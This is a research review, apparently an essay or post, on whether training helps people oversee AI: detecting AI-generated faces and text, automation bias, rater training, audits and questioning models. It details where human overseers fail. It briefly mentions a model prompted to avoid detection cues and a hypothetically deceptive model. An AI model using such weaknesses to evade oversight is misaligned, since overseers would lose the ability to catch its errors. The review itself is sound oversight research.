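| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | about 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | about 51% | −0.07 |
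| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | about 37% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | about 36% | 0.74 |

The negative d′ means that untrained people judged machine-made faces to be real more often than they judged real faces to be real. One explanation is that such generators produce faces close to the average, which seem familiar. Training removed this tendency in ordinary people, but they still did no better than chance. Super-recognisers benefited more, because after training they caught many more machine-made faces without mistaking more real ones for fakes.

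Gray and colleagues also ran a version in which people saw two faces side by side and picked the machine-made one, so a general tendency to say "fake" could not affect the result. Ordinary people were right 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers were right 54% of the time without training and 64% with it.

Selecting people therefore helped about as much as training them, and doing both helped much more than either alone. The trained and untrained groups were recruited separately, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Trained people also took nearly twice as long over each face, so some of their gain may have come from looking more carefully.

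Gray and colleagues did not retest participants later. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that another short programme still worked 20 days after training. That is encouraging, though researchers followed participants in the debiasing games for much longer.

People who are good at spotting machine-made faces may not be good at spotting other kinds of fake. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had people classify faces and voices as real or machine-made. Participants did better than chance on both, but being good at one did not mean being good at the other. A company that hired super-recognisers to check images would need to test them separately before asking them to check recordings.

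Scores also depend heavily on the choice of images. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) found that 54 untrained people correctly classified about 65% of both real and machine-made faces. Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognisers scored about the same, but on faces from a different source, and Sulimani and colleagues had cropped their images and turned them grey. As with the phishing emails, a trained group's score means little without an untrained group's score on the same material.

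### Why learned cues expire

A course can only teach people how genuine material differs from the output of existing generators. When a better generator comes out, some of those differences disappear. People who took the course keep looking for them, find none and conclude that the material is genuine.

Some cues even reverse their meaning over time. Many readers in Clark and colleagues' study expected a machine to make grammatical mistakes, which had been sensible a few years earlier. By the time of Russell and colleagues' study, the frequent chatbot users had learned that such mistakes were a sign of a human writer.

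Two earlier studies of face morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both can use the same identity document, come close to a controlled test of whether training stops helping once fakes lose their obvious flaws. As Gray and colleagues describe them, one study left in flaws such as blurred hair and jawlines, and training people to look for these flaws improved detection. The other removed the obvious flaws and trained people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but found no benefit.

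Russell and colleagues captured the process in a single person. Their five experts judged a new batch of articles from each source, and these are the shares of machine-written articles they caught:

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
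| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

OpenAI released o1-pro during the study. It used contractions and slang more freely than the earlier models, and the third expert took such informality as a sign of a human writer. The share of AI-written articles this expert caught fell from 93% to 17% between one batch and the next. The expert flagged no human articles in either batch, so tracking false accusations alone would not have revealed the drop.

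To produce the disguised articles, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues, turned the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of these articles. The task was harder, though, and the first expert wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written articles, up from 7% in the previous batch.

The majority vote was right on every disguised article because the experts relied on different clues. One looked at the names that models give to invented people, another at the flow of an article, and another at whether the quotations sounded natural. Russell and colleagues suggest teaching everyone all the clues, which might well improve each person's score. It could also make people's mistakes more alike, so that if a model's writing lost one widely taught clue, the whole group would misjudge it. A developer might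 do better to train different raters on different clues.

Some cues still worked when the model changed. Three of the experts had little or no experience with Claude, which another company makes, but still caught at least 97% of its articles. The second expert, who relied more on a list of overused words, caught only 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Broad impressions of how a text develops may stay useful for longer than particular words, though five people are too few to establish this.

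All of those models date from 2024. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) tested 1,054 people on news text from six models, and their 2,318 judgements were no better than chance for any model. The participants were ordinary readers, so the result does not show that frequent chatbot users have lost their skill. Accuracy also declined after about 30 texts, which matters for people who check outputs all day.

The evidence on newer image generators is similar. In an earlier study, super-recognisers could detect StyleGAN2 faces without training, but they could not detect the faces Gray and colleagues used, which came from StyleGAN3, itself a 2021 generator. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* tested pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E, and found that people could not tell which pictures were real even when they knew the person.

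The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* quotes Amy Dawel, who led a study that trained people successfully. She says that teaching people to look for visible flaws has had limited success, partly because "the AI is getting too good" and partly because fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious flaws. The second reason would apply even if generators stopped improving, since a fraudster needs only one good picture out of many.

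Automatic detectors, like people, seem to have trouble when the examples they learned from are out of date. According to the *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, the best detectors are nearly perfect on images from generators they were trained on, but their accuracy on unfamiliar generators ranges from 70% to 100%.

AI developers have an advantage over banks and police forces because they can show overseers a new model's output before the public sees it. Developers already know that this output is machine-made, but they need experts to label it as right or wrong, and most overseers need those expert labels to learn from. The cues overseers learn may also stop working sooner than those used in fraud detection if developers train the model on the overseers' approval.

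## Training people not to over-rely on automated advice

Overseers can miss errors that nobody tried to hide if they trust a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers who study aircraft and industrial plants have worried about it for decades, and some have tried to reduce it through training. Their experiments are closer to AI oversight than lie detection or forecasting is, because participants had to decide when to believe a machine that was usually right.

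### Why people stop checking

Checking an AI system's output takes effort and seldom finds an error. Suppose the system is right 98% of the time, a check takes two minutes and finds 60% of errors, and each missed error takes the overseer an hour to repair. The average check saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 60 minutes, or about 43 seconds, so an overseer who only wants to save time should stop checking. If a repair takes eight hours, the average saving is nearly six minutes and the check is worthwhile. But the consequences of a missed error often fall on someone else, such as a patient or a customer, while the overseer still has to do the checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them.

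Experience then strengthens the habit. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe a loop in which each correct recommendation raises people's trust, so they put less effort into checking. Because the machine is reliable, nothing bad happens, and they check still less. A set of 50 outputs from the system in the example has about a 36% chance of containing no errors, so even a careful reviewer may find none.

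AI agents add to the problem by repeatedly asking for permission to act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Researchers distinguish between checking too little, which they call complacency, and the errors that may follow. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error is following wrong advice. Complacency can cause both, but people also make commission errors after looking at all the evidence they need, so training that makes people check more may not be enough.

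### Letting trainees see the machine fail

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied these errors with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a part breaks, an automated aid diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. Participants can verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have two side tasks, which compete with checking for their attention. The computer records every click, so the researchers can measure checking separately from the decision to accept a diagnosis.

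In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation to test whether exposing trainees to rare failures of the aid would reduce complacency. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it might fail. People who accepted a false diagnosis tended to have checked less beforehand. It is less certain whether seeing failures made trainees less likely to accept a false diagnosis, because with 24 participants the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the two groups.

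Reichenbach and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, who first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. All of them heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half then saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. These are the numbers who accepted it:

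| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, but they also provide little evidence that it lasts through a long run of good advice, which is what overseers usually get. In the longer sessions, people who had seen an early failure still checked more, looking at 97% of the necessary information on average, compared with 92% for the others.

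Reichenbach and colleagues did not measure how often people rejected correct diagnoses. Participants' trust in the aid fell after a failure and recovered slowly, but this may not have made them reject correct diagnoses, because a complete check could show whether a diagnosis was right. Overseers of AI often have no such check. The experiment also did not test whether people would be more careful with a different aid.

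Of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. A rule requiring overseers to open every file would not have helped these five.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether caution about one function of the aid carried over to another. During training, half of their 24 participants saw the aid stay silent during two of ten faults. The rest only heard that it might fail. In the test that followed, the aid stayed silent during two faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis:

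| Error | Warned only | Warned and shown silent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone had little effect, and the warned group learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training. But seeing missed alarms did not make people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Conversely, in the team's earlier work, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

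These groups were very small, but the result is discouraging because caution about one function of a machine did not carry over even to another function of the same machine. An overseer who has practised on invented citations may be no more alert to an agent that deletes a file. Training would probably need to cover each important kind of failure, which is difficult when a new model may fail in ways nobody has seen.

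Manzey's later review with Raja Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but the Berlin experiments suggest that training can reduce the bias, at least for a few hours and for failures like those the trainee has seen.

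### Teaching people where a particular system fails

People who see a machine fail learn that it can be wrong, but not when it is likely to be. Another approach is to teach them which cases a particular AI system handles badly. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) prepared such lessons automatically and tested them on two tasks.

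In the first task, people used an AI detector to help them decide whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. The researchers collected decisions from 25 people who had received no lessons. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar images in which people relied on the detector too much or too little. A language model described each group in words, and the program refined the description by looking for images outside the group that fitted it and images inside the group that did not. One description might read "highways at night with no cars".

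Trainees worked through the groups one at a time. They judged an example, learned whether they and the detector had been right, and then read the description, saw more images from the group and received advice on whether to rely on the detector there. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. About 50 people took part in each version of the experiment:

| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Quiz questions: accuracy |
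|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Lessons improved accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 percentage points and made people faster. Simpler lessons, which gave feedback on examples without the descriptions or advice, produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. On the second task, multiple-choice questions answered with help from GPT-3.5, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations may have already helped people, since some indicated uncertainty. The AI was also far better than people at these questions, so people had less to gain from knowing when to ignore it.

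People who took the traffic-light lessons pressed the "Use AI" button in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% without lessons, so the training did not simply make them more suspicious. Mozannar and colleagues did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether trainees rejected more of the detector's errors, accepted more of its correct answers, or did both.

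Everyone also worked with the same detector they had learned about. Such a lesson could do harm after an update if people kept ignoring the AI in cases it now handled well, or kept trusting it in cases where it had become worse. Developers could rerun the algorithm for each new model, but they would need cases with known answers and a new sample of people's decisions.

Asking trainees to find the patterns themselves works less well. In an earlier study, Mozannar and two colleagues had people describe where a simulated AI made mistakes, and only half did so correctly. That half then performed significantly better than the rest.

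### General lessons about AI

A general course on AI would not need rewriting for every model and is much cheaper. Results so far are mixed, and the most direct test showed no benefit.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce that share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who read the text may also have rejected more of the correct advice. If so, they became slightly more suspicious but no better at noticing errors.

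Directly encouraging suspicion has not worked either. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse during the task. Urging them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary by the German research centre TRR 318.

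A workshop with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Some classes attended a two-hour workshop, where pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

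| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Pupils from the workshop also distinguished better between answers to good and poor prompts when judging whether the chatbot was right, and they got modestly higher marks. The small drop in their acceptance of good prompts could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the workshop's effects on acceptance of poor and good prompts, which Clerc and colleagues also tested. The prompt figures alone therefore don't rule out a general reluctance to accept suggestions. The follow-up questions and the judgements of answers are better evidence that pupils learned something specific.

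The workshop used different subjects from the science test, so the training showed some transfer across subjects. The study did not test transfer to a new AI system, since most pupils used the same model, GPT-4o mini, and the rest used others only because access failed. The school also assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues' pupils practised evaluating answers, while Puppart and Aru's students only read about it. This may explain the different results, but the studies also differed in age group, task and design.

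Warnings seem to work better against persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people saw either a general warning or none before talking to a language model that tried to change their views. The warning gave some protection. Resisting persuasion is easier than judging advice, because a person who resists everything the model says will be harder to persuade, while an overseer who did the same would also reject its correct answers.

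Some studies measure what people say about themselves instead of what they do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who acted out the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group did, while trust in AI fell in both groups. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested short health lessons on Australian adults without a university education. The lessons reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, such as those needing a doctor's judgement, and left their intention to ask safer ones about the same. This selectivity is desirable, but the study measured when people plan to consult an AI, not whether they would notice a wrong answer.

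Questionnaires may be a particularly poor way to judge such courses. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than others did. This correlation does not show that lessons cause overconfidence, but a course could easily raise people's ratings of themselves without improving their judgement.

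Overseers also need to admit when they cannot tell whether an answer is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit this, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The study leaves open whether teaching people how language models fail would help. Because its questions were chosen so that the AI was almost always wrong, the effect may differ with a more reliable adviser.

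### Experienced tutors and crowd workers

If short courses do little, years of experience with a subject might do more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, sometimes with a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right on 16 out of 20. When participants saw only its verdict, without an explanation, the results were as follows. (The first row and d′ are calculated from the other figures, treating the rejection of a wrong verdict as a catch and the rejection of a right one as a false alarm.)

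| | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | about 79% | about 87% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| d′ | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

The tutors rejected more of GPT-4's mistaken verdicts but also more of its correct ones, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Since most verdicts were correct, their scepticism lowered their overall accuracy, though the difference was not quite statistically significant in this condition. Both groups would have been more accurate, at 80%, if they had accepted every verdict, though they would then have caught no errors.

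Over-reliance explains only part of the agreement with wrong verdicts, because the examples GPT-4 got wrong were also hard for people. Without seeing any verdict, tutors got 52% of these examples wrong and crowd workers 54%. The wrong verdicts therefore added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the crowd workers'.

This is evidence about expertise, not training. The study did not assign people to become tutors, and the tutors were on average 17 years younger than the crowd workers. All the participants had just taken the same short module on effective praise. The tutors did not outperform the crowd workers when judging alone, so they may not have had much relevant expertise.

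Knowledge of the subject does appear to help in some other cases. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting good AI recommendations and rejecting misleading ones. The correlation was moderate (0.37) and may partly reflect general ability, but it fits with the art history lecture, which improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas feedback on their confidence did not.

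Changing how an AI presents its advice can have the same limitation as the tutors' scepticism. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several displays of advice that was right 75% of the time, and found that richer displays changed how often people agreed with the AI without helping them tell when it was wrong. With one display, people followed more of the correct advice than with another (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but they rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%).

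### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some overseers of AI systems to be competent. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 4, as originally adopted, applies to AI more widely. It requires providers and users of AI systems to do what they can to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy for the work.

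Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

None of the three articles sets an exam, a minimum catch rate or any other way to demonstrate competence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) still list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open research question, and write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". Mitchell and colleagues point out that existing frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it. They recommend training overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotating them and giving them work that preserves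 their skills, since long use of automation can erode the knowledge needed for checking.

A training attendance record would be weak evidence of competence under any of these duties. The students who read Puppart and Aru's text on ChatGPT's limitations could have produced such a record, but the text did not make them less likely to accept ChatGPT's mistakes.

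## Raters who judge model answers

Developers usually prepare raters to judge a model's answers by writing guidelines, screening applicants and having new raters practise on a few items. Later, they may audit a sample of the raters' work. Developers often check whether raters agree with one another, because that is much easier than finding out whether their judgments are correct.

### How developers prepare raters

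The large AI companies have published little about this preparation in recent years. Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed the public documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found few details about how companies select and train raters. Two accounts from 2022 are more informative, but practice may have changed a lot since then.

OpenAI screened the contractors who rated GPT-3's answers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. It revised its guidelines during the project. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when they rated answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor following the instructions could therefore rate a helpful but false answer highly in training and poorly in the evaluation.

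Anthropic left more to its raters' judgment. Its researchers mostly hired American workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept those who did the most work. They did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of quality, and they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping for a variety of views. This is defensible for questions of taste, which may have no correct rating, but it also leaves each rater to decide how much checking to do on questions of fact.

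Chalkidis found no further information about raters in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention outside platforms that engage and manage the workers, and list the kinds of tasks the workers do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether raters are better trained now than in 2022.

Small academic projects sometimes describe in full how they prepared and checked their raters. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), four experienced English teachers rated feedback on learners' writing without knowing whether a person or a program had written it. They attended a paid session in which a researcher demonstrated the task and watched them rate practice items. The team then reviewed 10% of each batch, plus ratings that looked suspicious, such as low marks for feedback written by people. The project did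 not test whether the session improved anyone's ratings.

### Teaching a shared standard

Managers who rate employees have a similar job, and psychologists have studied how to train them for decades. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted the training into four kinds. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, review the evidence for each. Effects are in standard deviations:

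| Training | What raters learn | Effect on the accuracy of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Common biases, such as giving everyone high marks | Mixed, and sometimes harmful |
| Performance dimension | What each quality on the form means | Rarely tested alone |
| Behavioural observation | How to notice and record what people do | 0.77, from few studies |
| Frame of reference | A shared standard, through scored examples | 0.83 in a 1994 meta-analysis, 0.50 in a 2012 one |

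In a typical frame-of-reference session, a trainer defines each quality and describes good, average and poor examples of it. Trainees watch a recording of someone at work, rate the person, and compare their ratings with an expert panel's. The trainer then explains the differences. *Teaching raters to see*, a 2026 article about assessing health professionals, describes the same sequence of examples, practice ratings, feedback and discussion.

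The lower estimate of 0.50 comes from *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). It is probably the better guide, because it draws on over four times as many studies as the 1994 meta-analysis. An effect of that size would put a typical trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. The gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the largest gains was in how closely a rater's marks followed the experts' marks from one employee to the next. This is encouraging, because a rater who only became harsher with everyone would not improve on that measure.

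Some of the published gains may still be overstated. According to *Rater training*, a later experiment on the components of these courses, earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made improvement easy to show. The experiment used a stricter control group and still found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. If a developer can run only part of such a course, the practice ratings are probably the part to keep.

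The training seems to work by changing what raters look for. In *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (2009), Gorman and Rentsch found that trained raters' idea of good performance was closer to a reference standard than a control group's. Raters whose idea was closer to the standard also rated more accurately.

Teaching raters about biases has a worse record. It reduces the biases but can also make ratings less accurate. For example, a manager who learns that lenient raters give too many high marks may start marking everyone down, including employees who deserved high marks. Hal Arkes raised a similar worry about debiasing in general.

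Rosales Sánchez and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with 85 students and 42 employees. People who had studied biases knew more about them, but people who had received all the kinds of training together rated task performance most like the experts did. This is weak evidence for combining the kinds of training, because the student groups had only 15 to 19 members each and people joined them according to when they were free. Every group, including the untrained one, got better at recalling what they had seen in a film as they repeated the test. Without the untrained group, the researchers could have mistaken that gain for an effect of the training.

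A developer could build a frame-of-reference course from answers that experts have already checked. Trainees might rate a summary that contains one invented figure, then see the expert's mark and learn why the figure matters more than the summary's clumsy style. I expect this to help raters who know too little about a subject or who weigh faults differently from experts. But the research was on rating employees, whose work nobody had optimised to please the people rating it. The training can also only bring raters closer to the experts' standard, so if the experts miss a kind of error, the course will teach raters to miss it too.

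### Why agreement can hide a shared error

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, of which 20 contain an invented source. Both accept all 80 good answers. Each checks a few sources and rejects a random ten of the 20 bad answers. On average they agree on 90 answers, and each judges 90 correctly. They then meet to settle their differences and decide to accept any answer that cites a source. Now they agree on all 100 answers, but each judges only 80 correctly.

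Agreement among raters can also fall as their judgement improves. Raters who approve nearly everything agree almost perfectly, but when they start to notice errors, they will not all notice the same ones. Statistics that correct for chance agreement do not solve this problem, because they still compare raters with one another rather than with the truth.

In Wen and colleagues' programming study, evaluators tended to make the same errors. Different evaluators' verdicts on the same programs correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only at 0.49 with whether the programs worked. If the verdicts had only correctness in common, two evaluators would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They must have shared something else, most likely the habit of running a few simple tests and trusting the result.

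Careful preparation does not rule this out. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three people used a list of 72 labels to classify what teachers were asking an AI platform to do, after three rounds of practice and discussion to align their understanding. Five AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then labelled the same messages. On a scale from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical labels), the people scored 0.52 with one another and 0.30 with the models, so the models did worse by this measure.

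An education expert then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 cases where the expert preferred either a person's labels or a model's, they chose the person's 51.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. For some labels, the people agreed with one another fairly well but the expert sided with the models. When only a model had applied the label for English language skills, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time, compared with 30% when only a person had. The people seem to have shared too narrow an idea of that label. For other labels, such as one for teaching materials adapted to different levels, the expert strongly preferred the people's judgement.

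The study used only one expert, whose own reading may have been unusual, and the figures for a single label typically rest on about 18 disputed cases. Liu and colleagues did not measure the three people's judgement before their discussions, so the narrow reading may have been there from the start. Their result shows that calibration sessions can leave a shared error in place, but not that the sessions caused it.

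### An audit of working reviewers

Companies can check reviewers against people outside the group. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, by Luo and Gao of Meta, describes how to do this for reviewers who judge conversations between customers and a business's AI agent. A reviewer and an AI judge first label each conversation separately, so the AI's verdict can't influence the reviewer's. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the AI's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and reviewers also get test items with known answers mixed into their normal work.

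Luo and Gao score reviewers by net detection rate, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reviewer with rates of 60% and 15% scores 0.45, while accepting everything or flagging conversations at random scores zero. The measure also indicates how much of a real change the reviewers will detect. If *p* is the true share of failures, the share they report is on average

false-alarm rate + net detection rate × *p*

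If the agent's failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, the reviewer who scores 0.45 would report a fall from 24% to 19.5%, less than half of the real improvement.

Over four and a half months, the reviewers' net detection rate rose by between 0.11 and 0.16 on four kinds of judgement, such as whether the model had failed at something it should have been able to do. The AI judge's rate rose by between 0.17 and 0.55. An increase of 0.11 would be valuable if training had caused it, because the reviewers would detect another 1.1 points of every ten-point change in the failure rate.

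But the guidelines, the AI judge and the sample of audited conversations changed in the same months, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effects of those changes. The reviewers and the AI judge used the same guidelines and process for settling disagreements, so an improvement in one could have helped the other. The company also reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on regular tests, so some of the gain may have come from changing who did the work. The results cover one agent in one locale, and there was no comparison group of untrained reviewers.

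The later results are another reason for caution. The reviewers' scores stayed flat for a further ten weeks, and then their labels agreed with the auditors' on every kind of judgement. Luo and Gao treat this agreement, which would normally count as a perfect score, as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers. An audit is useful only while the auditors can find mistakes that the reviewers miss.

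### Questioning a model that is usually right

Raters may also be able to catch errors by questioning the model. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They first gave their own answer and then talked to GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Each person's four questions included exactly three that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

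Everyone took a tutorial of about 18 minutes on how to question the model. They learned to ask for specific facts before asking for help with the whole question, to present each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, and to ask for detailed reasoning. Half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
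| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People would have done at least as well by accepting whatever the model said. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who read them were more often right on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. This result was exploratory and needs repeating, but Recchia and colleagues did not find a matching loss on the questions the model got right. However, the arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. The other group had mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, which helps the score when the model is right 75% of the time.

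The 192 people each faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (about 38%) answered it correctly. The overall figures imply that they also answered wrongly on about 18% of the questions the model had got right, and subtracting this from the 38% gives a net detection rate of only about 0.2. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's statements, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. The other 12 were mostly slips and guesses.

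All 192 people had the same tutorial, so the study cannot show whether it helped. Even after learning these questioning techniques, they did no better than the model they were checking. They would also have fewer contradictions to find if the model were consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

The study included a small test of the superjudge idea, that models could learn from the best human judges. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each person's conversations and told it to imitate that person's questioning method on 72 new questions. They offered a £6 bonus to anyone whose method raised the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Nobody earned it, though one person's method came close, raising accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That person had held long conversations that prompted the model to reconsider, so the gain may come more from the extra reasoning than from any special skill at judging.

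More time and better pay did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. The list did not improve accuracy, and in the first wave of participants it seemed to reduce it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

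### Why an earlier experiment looked more successful

The questioning techniques came from a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on the factual questions, which came from exams in many subjects. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, both in the original experiment and in a repeat. This suggests that some people succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

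Deferring to the model on unfamiliar subjects can work well even if the person never notices an error in them. Suppose a person knows the subject of 40% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, while the model gets 70% of all questions right. If the person defers on the other 60%, the pair will score 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 80%. If a newer model gets 96% right, the same strategy also scores about 96%, so the person adds nothing.

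Questioning the model may still have been useful, despite the reanalysis. People probably asked more on hard questions, where they would have done worse anyway. Deferring to the model also does not explain why people beat it on the experiment's other task, which involved long reading passages. But the result is a good reason to test overseers on questions they cannot answer themselves, and to compare them with someone who accepts everything the model says.

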